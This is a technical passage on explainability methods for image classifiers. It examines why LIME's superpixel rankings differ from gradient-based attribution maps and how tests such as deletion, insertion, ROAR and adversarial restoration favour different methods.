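LIME's coefficient is 1 for a superpixel that contains the whole shape. If the shape spans two superpixels, each gets 0.5, and if it spans five, each gets 0.06. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed this pattern on a handwritten digit by running LIME five times with 1,000 perturbed copies of the image and the default kernel.

LIME divides a shape's importance evenly between the superpixels it extends over, but the total shrinks when there are three or more. For a shape worth 1, the total is 0.75 over three superpixels and 0.31 over five. Each of the five gets about 0.06, so a small feature worth 0.1 in a single superpixel would outrank every part of the shape. The score doesn't depend on how much of the shape a superpixel contains. If 99 pixels of the shape are in one superpixel and one pixel is in another, both superpixels get 0.5.

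A gradient map of this detector would be blank, because the output is constant except at the threshold, where it jumps. LIME can rank the superpixels because it makes large changes to the image. The output of a ReLU network doesn't jump like this, but a very steep or saturated response can have a similar effect.

### What the fill leaves behind

By default, LIME replaces a missing superpixel with its own mean colour. In a linear model with weight λ_u for pixel u, this gives superpixel J_j the coefficient

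β_j = Σ_{u in J_j} λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u),

where ξ_u is the pixel's original value and ξ̄_u its replacement. Suppose a superpixel contains 700 pixels of plain sky, each with a value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.01. With a black fill, its coefficient is 700 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 5.6. With its mean colour, it is 0, because the fill changes nothing.

In a linear model, a superpixel whose weights are all equal gets a coefficient of 0, whatever its texture, because its pixels' deviations from the mean cancel. The default segmentation makes the problem worse because it groups pixels of similar colour, which a mean-colour fill changes least. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important superpixel could also score near zero in a non-linear model if its fill resembles the original.

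Other plain colours have the same weakness wherever they resemble the image. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fills on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME didn't rank the band-aid highest with any of them, although a gradient map of the same network, Inception V3, indicated that the band-aid mattered. They suggest that the outline of a filled superpixel can also reveal what it contained. This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how often all plain fills fail.

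Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested the effect of the fill more systematically. They ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The regions agreed only slightly more than random selections would. LIME's ranking can therefore depend heavily on the fill colour, which is not part of the network.

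LIME probably gives a different ranking because masking much of an image distorts the network's predictions. When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image in small patches, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. Training the network on images with missing patches reduced the problem. A vision transformer avoided it by leaving out the missing patches, which a convolutional network can't do because its filters need a complete grid of pixels.

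### Filling gaps with a generative model

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, replaced plain fills with plausible image content from DeepFill-v1, a generative model that completes missing parts of photographs. They called this version of LIME "LIME-G". Their ordinary LIME filled removed superpixels with grey instead of each superpixel's mean colour.

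One experiment tested how well each fill removes an object by cutting the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filling the gaps. Inception V3 recognised 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after a grey fill and 8.9% after a generated fill. Random noise lowered the figure further, to 4.4%, but noise can also prevent recognition by making the image strange, so a low figure alone doesn't show that a fill is good.

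On ResNet-50, the generated fills improved LIME's scores a little:

| Test | LIME, grey fill | LIME-G, generated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Error in locating the object, ImageNet | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Deletion score, ImageNet | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Deletion score, Places365 | 0.1919 | 0.1582 |

Places365 is a dataset of scene photographs. A third test measures whether the network can recognise the class from a small crop around the highlighted area, and the two versions scored about the same. These tests compare each map with an object or with the network's output, so they don't measure how much the fill changed the ranking. The ranking could change a lot even when the average scores are similar.

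A generated fill can also restore the feature that LIME is meant to remove. Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer model, and removed a superpixel containing three rose hips. A few red pixels remained outside its boundary, and LaMa regenerated the rose hips from them. When the researchers enlarged the gap by 8 pixels on every side, the rose hips no longer reappeared and the class probability dropped. But the enlarged gaps overlap neighbouring superpixels, so each score includes some of the effect of removing the neighbours' edges.

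Lindl and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that generated fills are always more realistic than plain ones. They used Inception V3 to compute features for altered images and for 10,000 real photographs, then measured the distance between the two sets. The distance was 6.7 with LaMa, 30.5 with mean colours and 56.5 with DeepFill. By this measure, DeepFill's images were the least realistic of the three, so realism alone may not explain why DeepFill helped LIME in the earlier tests. Those tests, however, compared it with grey rather than mean colours.

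### A new random seed changes the ranking

LIME draws new randomly perturbed copies of the image on each run, so two runs on the same image and network give different coefficients. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measures this variation by running LIME several times with the same superpixels and averaging the Spearman correlations between all pairs of runs.

Agarwal and Nguyen made a similar measurement on 1,000 images from each dataset. They ran LIME five times per image, with 500 copies each time, and correlated the full-size maps.

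| Images | Superpixels | LIME, grey fill | LIME-G, generated fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.573 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet | 150 | 0.155 | 0.379 |
| Places365 | 50 | 0.594 | 0.722 |
| Places365 | 150 | 0.201 | 0.511 |

With 150 superpixels and a grey fill, LIME's rankings barely correlated between runs, so they could not have closely matched a gradient method's ranking either. If the noise is independent between runs, LIME's correlation with any other map can't exceed the square root of its correlation between runs. That limit is about 0.39 when the correlation between runs is 0.155, and about 0.76 when it is 0.573.

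This limit multiplies with the limit from ties. If 30% of a gradient map's rank variance lies between superpixels, LIME with 150 superpixels would reach a rho of about 0.55 × 0.39 = 0.21, even if its noise-free scores matched the gradient map's regional averages perfectly. With 50 superpixels and the same 30%, it would reach 0.42. In practice, smaller superpixels capture more of the gradient map's variance, which raises the limit from ties, but they also make LIME's scores noisier unless it uses more copies.

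With more superpixels, each one accounts for less of the output on average, so its coefficient is harder to distinguish from noise. If the perturbed copies of the image have equal weights, the standard error of a coefficient is about 2σ/√n, where n is the number of copies and σ is the standard deviation of the outputs around the surrogate model's predictions. For 500 copies and a σ of 0.2, the standard error is 0.018. If the coefficients add up to 1, their average is 0.02 for 50 superpixels but only 0.007 for 150, well below the standard error.

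More copies would make LIME's rankings more stable. If the noise variance halves whenever the number of copies doubles, LIME's default of 1,000 copies would raise the grey-fill self-correlation on ImageNet from 0.57 to about 0.73 for 50 superpixels and from 0.16 to about 0.27 for 150. Reaching 0.9 would take about 3,400 copies for 50 superpixels and about 25,000 for 150. These estimates are rough, partly because the version of LIME that Agarwal and Nguyen describe sets many coefficients to zero, which could make its rankings less stable than those of ridge regression.

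Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires is too large to help in choosing how many to use. It grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷.

The noise depends partly on the fill. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the network often gave the original class a probability near zero in grey copies, whichever superpixels were missing, so those copies contained little information about which superpixels mattered. In a sample of 100,000 grey copies, about a fifth had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom, as the most likely class. With generated fills, the probability for a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, often stayed high until the dog's eye was missing, so LIME-G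 highlighted the eye in every run.

LIME can be much more stable under other conditions. Re Depaolini and Hasson found correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 between LIME maps from separately trained versions of a network. They used 1,200 masked copies of each image, up to 150 superpixels and the image's mean colour as the fill, and removed only 30% of the superpixels on average. Their networks also predicted a rating instead of a class probability, so a masked image was less likely to produce an output near zero. If they used the same random masks for all versions, the correlations would also leave out some of the sampling noise.

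### When LIME resembles integrated gradients

When these differences are small or absent, LIME and a gradient method can agree closely. In a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is exactly the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, provided that both methods use the same fill. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore expected the two to be similar for any network whose output changes smoothly between the image and its mean-colour version. They approximated LIME's coefficients by

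β_j ≈ Σ_{u in J_j} (ξ_u − ξ̄_u) g_u,

where g_u is the derivative for pixel u, averaged over 20 steps between the image and the mean-colour version. The right side is the sum of integrated gradients over the superpixel, with the mean-colour version as the baseline.

They tested this on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger photographs from an ImageNet competition. For each image, they took the superpixels with the highest positive scores under each method and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

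| Network | Images | Layers | Jaccard index, top 5 | Jaccard index, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

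Even the lowest values are far above chance. Two random lists of five out of 60 superpixels, the average number in these images, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. For InceptionV3, the index of 0.35 means that about half of each list also appears in the other, not a third as Garreau and Mardaoui write, because the index divides the number of shared superpixels by the number that appear in at least one list. For MobileNetV2, about 60% of each list appears in the other.

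This is good evidence that LIME and gradient methods don't have to disagree. Both methods used the same superpixels and fill, so those can't explain why half of the top five differed on InceptionV3. One remaining cause is that LIME uses random combinations of superpixels, while integrated gradients fades the whole image evenly. The other is noise from LIME's 1,000 copies. Without a second run of LIME on each image, the experiment can't separate the two.

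Agreement fell from 0.71 to 0.43 as the networks got deeper, which fits the idea that deep networks are less smooth. But the larger networks also processed different images, so depth alone may not explain the drop.

### Changing one cause at a time

A small model shows how each cause can change the ranking. It has ten pixels in five superpixels of two pixels each. Superpixels A, B, C and D each contain one white pixel with value 1 and one black pixel with value 0. Superpixel E contains two grey pixels with value 0.5. The output is

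f = abc + 0.3d + 0.4e,

where a, b, c and d are the differences between the first and second pixel in A, B, C and D, and e is the sum of the two pixels in E. The first term is a feature that needs all three of A, B and C. For this image, the output is 1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.7.

The table starts with integrated gradients and turns it into LIME one change at a time. Each row keeps the changes of the rows above it.

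| Change | A, B and C, each | D | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: single pixels, black baseline | 0.33 and 0 | 0.30 and 0 | 0.20 and 0.20 | White pixels of A, B, C; white pixel of D; E; black pixels |
| Units: sum over superpixels | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 | E; A, B, C; D |
| Fill: mean colour instead of black | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 | A, B, C; D; E |
| Distance: half of the superpixels missing | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | D; A, B, C; E |

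Summing over superpixels moves E to the top, because its two moderate scores add up to more than the single high score in A, B or C. Filling with the mean colour then moves E to the bottom, because E's fill is identical to the original. Removing half of the superpixels moves D to the top, because the feature in A, B and C is rarely complete.

The last row uses all 32 possible copies. With 1,000 randomly sampled copies, D would fall below A in about 1% of runs, and with 100, in about a quarter of runs.

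The same procedure works on a real network. It involves correlating the superpixel scores before and after each change, for many images, and repeating each LIME run with a new seed. The correlation between repeated runs shows how much the scores vary from noise alone, so a change has an effect beyond noise only if the correlation across it is lower. The effect of a change can also depend on the order of the changes, so more than one order is worth trying. In the small model, switching to the mean colour affects E whether or not the units change first, but E can reach the top only if the scores are summed over superpixels while the baseline is still black. A comparison that starts from the vanilla gradient would need one more change, from sensitivity to contribution.

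### The same causes in occlusion, RISE and KernelSHAP

Occlusion, RISE and KernelSHAP share only some of LIME's differences from gradient methods. The last column of this table gives each method's scores in the small model when all four use the same superpixels and the mean-colour fill.

| Method | Usual units | Usual share of the image missing | Random sampling | Scores of A, B, C; D; E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
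| Occlusion | Overlapping patches | One patch | No | 1; 0.30; 0 |
| KernelSHAP | Superpixels | From one superpixel to all but one | Yes | 0.33; 0.30; 0 |
| LIME | Superpixels | About half | Yes | 0.25; 0.30; 0 |
| RISE | Randomly shifted grid cells | About half | Yes | 0.80; 0.825; 0.675 |

RISE and LIME give the same order here because both depend on the average output with a superpixel present. With equal weights, LIME subtracts the overall average from this and doubles the result, which doesn't change the order. The usual differences between their rankings therefore come mostly from units, fills and sampling noise. KernelSHAP usually has the same units as LIME and can have the same fill, so comparing those two isolates the effect of how many superpixels are missing. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, but on photographs with few segments, where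 this effect can only be small.

Occlusion has no sampling noise, but its ranking depends strongly on the size of the patch. Agarwal and Nguyen used five patches between 5 and 53 pixels wide on the same images and found an average rho of 0.40 between the maps. The ranking also depends on what fills the patch. A 53-pixel grey patch outside the box around the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a generated fill. A grey patch can therefore make the background seem more important than it is.

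Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*, compared all four kinds of perturbation method with gradient methods on a ResNet-101 and 1,246 PASCAL photographs. They scored each method by dividing the area where the highlighted pixels and the object overlapped by the total area the two covered. LIME scored 29.2%, occlusion 29.6%, RISE 33.7% and SHAP 22.4%. The gradient methods ranged from 19.0% for Guided Grad-CAM to 39.7% for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, with gradient times input at 19.9%, vanilla gradient at 24.8% and SmoothGrad at 34.5%. LIME and vanilla gradient differed by 4.4 percentage points, while gradient times input and SmoothGrad, both gradient methods, differed by 14.6, so the two families don't form separate groups on this measure.

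## Which ranking should be believed when two differ?

Nobody knows the correct ranking of the pixels in a photograph, so researchers test rankings indirectly. Each test checks one property that a good ranking should have, such as whether removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the class probability. A ranking can pass one test and fail another, and some tests favor one family of methods by design.

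### Eleven methods on ResNet-50

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers 13 methods, eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Two of the methods work only on transformers, which leaves 11 for ResNet-50.

| Method | Peak in box | Attribution in outline | Faithfulness estimate | Sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.138 | 0.770 | 0.461 |
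| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.44 | −0.001 | 0.905 | 0.626 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | – | 0.035 | 0.887 | 0.616 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | – | 0.034 | 0.963 | 0.616 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.107 | 0.242 | 0.344 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.082 | 0.607 | 0.593 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.229 | 0.273 | 0.597 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.178 | 0.189 | 0.471 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | – | 0.160 | 0.938 | 0.509 |
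| RISE | 0.82 | – | 0.170 | 0.327 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.94 | – | 0.015 | 1.312 | 0.760 |

The first two columns measure localisation. "Peak in box" is the share of images in which the highest-ranked pixel lies inside a box around the object. A random pixel would score about 0.6, because the boxes are large and usually central, and any smooth map centred on the object scores close to 1. "Attribution in outline" is the share of the total attribution within the object's exact outline. This test is much harder, and a random map scores 0.18. On Swin-B, a transformer, Grad-CAM scored 1.00 with the box but only 0.51 with the outline. Nishankar and colleagues didn't compute the outline score for the perturbation methods, so it can't be used to choose between LIME and a gradient method when their rankings differ.

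The faithfulness estimate covers pixels in small groups and measures how well their attribution predicts the change in output. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored highest and LIME scored close to zero. RISE and occlusion came third and fourth, so LIME's low score isn't typical of perturbation methods. On MaxViT-S, a transformer, Grad-CAM's estimate was negative (−0.093). After correction for testing five measures, the differences between methods just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

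A related measure, faithfulness correlation, was uninformative. It changes a random set of 224 features, repeats this 20 times, and correlates each set's attribution with the change in output. All the averages were between −0.072 and 0.085, and the scores of single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Chance alone would produce that spread, since the correlation of two unrelated quantities over 20 trials has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. More trials or larger sets of features might give a clearer result.

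Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly, so a low value means a stable map. LIME was the least stable method on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues report fixed random seeds for SmoothGrad, VarGrad and RISE but don't mention one for LIME, so some of its instability may be sampling noise. A stable map can also be wrong, since a map that never changed would score perfectly.

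Sparseness measures how concentrated the attribution is, using a version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. LIME had the highest score on seven of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of quality, because sparseness depends on map resolution as well as selectivity, and a coarse map can look selective merely because it consists of a few large patches.

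The effect of resolution can go either way. Averaging positive scores over blocks of pixels evens them out, so it can only lower the Gini coefficient, and RISE, which is also coarse, had the lowest coefficient, 0.034. That value probably has more to do with RISE's formula, which gives an irrelevant pixel the average output over all masks instead of zero, so the scores are all large and close together. The benchmark's protocol requires rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, which should have removed this effect, but a smooth map that covered that range could hardly have had such a low coefficient.

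### A threshold can choose the winner

Many localisation tests turn the map into a highlighted area by keeping every pixel above a threshold. Aksoy used the melanoma ResNet-18 and its 500 skin photographs to study how much this threshold matters. The score is again the overlap between the highlighted area and the lesion.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
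| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranked fourth of seven methods when pixels had to exceed a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its score was the same at all three thresholds, and it rose because the other methods' scores fell. Gradient maps usually have a few extreme pixels, so when a map is rescaled to a maximum of 1, few of its other pixels exceed 0.7.

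The choice of threshold changed the score of integrated gradients but not its rank, which was last at all three thresholds. Its score over all thresholds was 33% lower than its score at 0.3 and 203% higher than its score at 0.7, a swing of 236 points. Aksoy writes that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but this figure describes the difference in scores.

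Combining 19 thresholds, as Aksoy proposes, removes the need to choose one. With the thresholds combined, XRAI came first with 0.184, ahead of LIME with 0.141 and integrated gradients with 0.061. But the result still depends on how a method scales its pixel scores. If two pixels have scores of 1 and 0.6, both pass a threshold of 0.5. Squaring the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but turns 0.6 into 0.36, so the second pixel is no longer highlighted. A test of rankings should highlight the same number of top pixels for each method, for example the top 5%, 10% and 20%.

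### Deletion and insertion curves

Localisation tests compare a map with what people consider relevant. If a network recognises greyhounds by the grass, a correct map highlights the grass and fails the test. Deletion and insertion tests avoid this problem because they use only the network's output.

The deletion test, which Hartley and colleagues used on SWAG and LIME, removes the highest-ranked pixels first. A small area under the probability curve indicates a good ranking. The insertion test starts from a black or blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

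The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2x₃, used earlier to illustrate saturation, shows how much the choice between rankings depends on the test. At the image (1, 0.6, 1) its output is 1.2. Integrated gradients ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3. Blackening them in that order lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the area under this curve is 0.53 if the three steps together have length 1. The test in the last column of the table uses tiny changes instead of blackening. It first alters every pixel slightly to lower the output as much as possible, then restores the pixels in order. The score is the area under the curve showing the share of the lost output recovered.

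| Ranking | Deletion, low is good | Insertion, high is good | Tiny changes, high is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and LIME: 1, 2, 3 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Occlusion: 1, 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad: 3, then 1 and 2 tied | 0.73 or 0.87 | 0.67 or 0.53 | 0.83 |

Each test favours different methods. Deletion favours integrated gradients and LIME, because the output stays high until both pixels 1 and 2 are gone. Insertion favours occlusion, because pixel 1 alone saturates the first term and pixel 3 then adds more than pixel 2. Tiny changes favour the gradient, because only pixel 3 then has any effect. Han and colleagues likewise found that, on tabular data, each group of methods did best with its own kind of alteration.

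Passing the deletion test shows that the output depends on the top pixels when the chosen fill replaces them. A black fill favours methods that also compare the image with black, such as integrated gradients with a black baseline, occlusion and RISE. The test also tends to favour fine-grained maps over superpixels.

### Adversarial changes instead of removal

Blackened images look unlike anything in the training data, which may itself lower the probability. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) tested how serious this problem is by adding two dummy maps to 14 real methods. One was random numbers, and the other was the output of an edge detector that doesn't use the network. A sound test should rank the random map last and the edge map second to last.

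The experiments covered five convolutional networks on each of three datasets: ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays. Deletion ranked the random map last in only two of these 15 combinations, and the random map's average deletion score across all 15 was better than Grad-CAM's. Insertion into a blurred image did better, ranking the random map last in 12 combinations.

Nieradzik and colleagues replace removal with an adversarial attack, which changes an image slightly to make the network err. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, adds

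δ = ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

to each colour value, where L is the network's loss for the correct class and ε is 1/255. Every value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 therefore moves up or down by just 1. The test then restores the pixels in order of rank and records how quickly the class probability recovers. Both dummies took the last two places in all 15 combinations. The probability rose or stayed level in 97% of steps, compared with 67% for insertion into a black image, so fewer unexpected drops disturbed the curve.

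| Map | Adversarial test, high is good | Blurred insertion, high is good | Deletion, low is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.772 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| Random numbers | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

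SmoothGrad came first on the adversarial test, and Nieradzik and colleagues call it the best map currently available. Their test, however, favours gradients by design. For a small ε, the attack raises the loss by about

ε × Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|,

so restoring value i removes about ε|∂L/∂x_i| of the damage. The best order is then simply the order of the absolute gradient. SmoothGrad and vanilla gradient approximate this order, so their success shows that they measure sensitivity, which is what they should measure. On blurred insertion, which makes much larger changes, vanilla gradient came last of the 14 real methods.

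The same bias may affect an experiment on SmoothGrad's noise level. Nieradzik and colleagues tried four levels on one image. The lowest, 0.01, scored best on their test, while the highest, 0.5, scored best on deletion, even though its map had visible grid patterns. They take this as evidence for their test because the 0.01 map also looked best. But weak noise should score better on a test that changes each value by 1/255, because it keeps SmoothGrad close to the gradient at the original image.

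The result is good evidence for SmoothGrad over vanilla gradient when the question is about tiny changes, although the gap of 0.018 is small. It doesn't help decide between SmoothGrad and LIME, because the 14 methods didn't include LIME, RISE or occlusion.

### Retraining after removal

An older answer to the problem of strange images is to train a network on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019, as Duan, Li and colleagues recount in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. ROAR computes an attribution map for every training and test image, removes the top-ranked pixels from each image, trains a new network on the result and measures how far its accuracy falls. A larger fall means a better ranking. Because the new network was trained on incomplete images, their strangeness no longer explains the fall.

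ROAR tests whether the top pixels contain information that a new network can't find elsewhere, not whether the original network used them. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their ears and a correct ranking puts the ears first. A new network trained on images without the ears can learn to recognise dogs by their muzzles, so accuracy hardly changes and the correct ranking scores poorly.

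The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method always highlights the whole bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. Rong and colleagues identified this problem and proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which fills each gap with noisy values interpolated from its surroundings and needs no retraining. ROAR therefore probably gives lower scores to maps with clear outlines. It may also give lower scores to speckled maps, since a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. Maps that mark broad areas without tracing the object should therefore score well.

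ROAR is also impractical for slow methods. At the running times Nishankar and colleagues measured, computing maps for ImageNet's 1.3 million training images on one graphics card would take about three weeks with LIME and more than five months with occlusion.

### Randomising the weights

The randomisation experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* is another test. If a map hardly changes when random weights replace the trained ones, it can't explain much about what the network has learned. Gradient times input and integrated gradients did badly on this test when the comparison ignored the signs of the pixel scores.

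Some methods still produce maps that keep much of their structure after randomisation. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation kept a rank correlation of 0.34 between its maps before and after full randomisation of VGG-16. It also reports that the routes by which attribution travels backward through a network changed drastically after randomisation of only the last layer, even where the maps stayed similar. Similar maps therefore don't imply that the same calculation produced them.

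A correct ranking should pass this test, but a wrong one can pass too. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because new weights would give a completely different map. Binder and colleagues pointed out that the test favours noisy methods for the same reason. LIME computes its superpixels from the image alone, so their outlines stay the same when the weights are randomised. A similarity measure that responds to outlines will therefore find more agreement than one that compares the order of the superpixels.

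### Images in which the relevant region is known

A more direct approach is to construct images where researchers know which region can matter. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* does this with grids of four photographs, using VGG19 and ResNet152. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the chosen class, so a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

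In the simplest version of the test, the network processes a whole grid of photographs at once, each from a different class. Most gradient methods did poorly when they explained the input pixels: positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. When all methods explained only the last feature maps, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes from explaining a much smaller part of the network.

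Even in this test, attribution outside the right photograph isn't necessarily wrong. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the score of the other. A stricter version, DiFull, removes this possibility by processing the photographs separately and computing each class score from its own photograph only. Photographs in two opposite corners show the same class, but only one of them can influence the score being explained.

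Gradient methods were necessarily almost perfect on DiFull, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both copies of the repeated class because it averages the derivatives over each feature map, which discards the information about which copy they came from. DiFull can show whether a method excludes disconnected pixels, but not whether it ranks the connected ones correctly.

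RISE did poorly on all versions with 1,000 masks. The explanation given is that irrelevant pixels receive credit when they share a mask with relevant ones. The scoring may also have contributed. If RISE gives pixels in the right photograph an average score of 0.6 and all the others 0.5, its ranking is perfect, but its localisation score is only 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.29. Subtracting the average output over all masks first would give a fairer result.

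Blurring the maps improved localisation considerably. On VGG19, integrated gradients with a blur 257 pixels wide localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The correlation between the two methods' localisation scores also rose from 0.30 to 0.78, so they succeeded and failed on the same images more often. But the blur is wider than each photograph in the grid, which is 224 pixels wide, so the higher correlation shows agreement about which photograph matters and is almost no evidence of agreement about the order of pixels within it. For gradient times input, blurring helped on VGG19 but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation.

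Computer-generated scenes offer more control because researchers can render a scene again without one object or part, instead of covering it with an artificial fill. Nishankar and colleagues list two such benchmarks, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, but use neither. Results on generated scenes may not carry over to photographs, where objects and backgrounds are less distinct.

Coarse maps can gain an unfair advantage in any test that scores only the highest-ranked pixel. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, KernelSHAP placed that pixel inside the object's outline in 96% of images, the best result in *Playing the Network Backward*. But all pixels in KernelSHAP's top superpixel tie for first place, and the test counted a success if any of them lay on the object. KernelSHAP lost its lead when the test instead used one pixel drawn at random from the top superpixel.

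### Do the tests agree with each other?

If the tests measured a single quality, they would put the methods in roughly the same order. The ResNet-50 scores from Nishankar and colleagues let us check this for the eleven methods. A positive value here means that methods that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other, where low sensitivity and high sparseness count as good.

| Pair of measures | Spearman's rho |
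|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate and sensitivity | 0.71 |
| Peak in box and sensitivity | 0.39 |
| Peak in box and faithfulness estimate | 0.32 |
| Peak in box and sparseness | 0.05 |
| Faithfulness estimate and sparseness | −0.69 |
| Sensitivity and sparseness | −0.69 |

With eleven methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 in absolute value to be clearly different from zero. Localisation is therefore only weakly related to faithfulness, if at all. The sparsest maps tended to be the least stable and the least faithful. LIME produced the sparsest maps, but it came last for stability and second to last for the faithfulness estimate.

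The same test can rank attribution methods differently on different networks. Duan and colleagues compared eight backpropagation-based methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets. They removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first and measured the fall in accuracy. They called two rankings of the methods strongly correlated if rho was above 0.8.

- Between different networks on the same dataset, 2 of 18 comparisons reached this level.
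- Between different datasets on the same network, 5 of 18 did.
- Between removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels first, none of nine did.

ROAD's more careful filling didn't help. None of the correlations between four test cases was strong, and the order of the methods was stable only between training stages of the same network.

The tests of Nieradzik and colleagues were also inconsistent across their 15 combinations of network and dataset. The average Kendall's tau between two combinations was 0.24 for deletion, 0.43 for blurred insertion and 0.47 for the adversarial test. Such consistency is desirable but can be misleading, since a test that always preferred the most gradient-like map would be very consistent.

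Duan and colleagues combine their 26 test cases into one leaderboard, based on how often each method beats each of the others. Gradient times input came first with a score of 2.32, integrated gradients second with 2.07, and vanilla gradient fourth with −0.05. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that one method beats the other, so gradient times input is expected to beat integrated gradients in only about 56% of comparisons and vanilla gradient in about 91%.

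This contradicts the adversarial test, where vanilla gradient beat integrated gradients. The two tests change pixels by different amounts, which explains the difference well. Removing a pixel changes its value by a large amount that depends on the original value, so a score that includes that value has an advantage. The adversarial test changes every value by the same tiny amount, so multiplying by the pixel value only distorts the ranking.

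### Can averaging or training remove the disagreement?

No test shows that one method is clearly best, so one option is to combine them. This could help because their maps differ considerably. Nieradzik and colleagues correlated the maps from different methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found an average Pearson's r of only 0.48 on ResNet-50 and 0.22 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

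Averaging helps when the maps measure the same thing with independent errors. SmoothGrad is the clearest case, because it averages many noisy versions of one quantity. Averaging different quantities can produce a ranking with no clear meaning. In the saturated example, integrated gradients ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, while vanilla gradient puts pixel 3 first and ties the others. Averaging the ranks gives 1.75, 2.25 and 2, so the combined order is 1, 3, 2. This order does worse than integrated gradients on deletion and worse than vanilla gradient on tiny changes. It does best on insertion because it happens to match occlusion's order, but neither of the averaged methods measures what occlusion measures.

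An average also depends on which methods are included. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are identical in a network without biases, so including both counts the same ranking twice. Averaging scores instead of ranks gives the most weight to the method with the largest scores.

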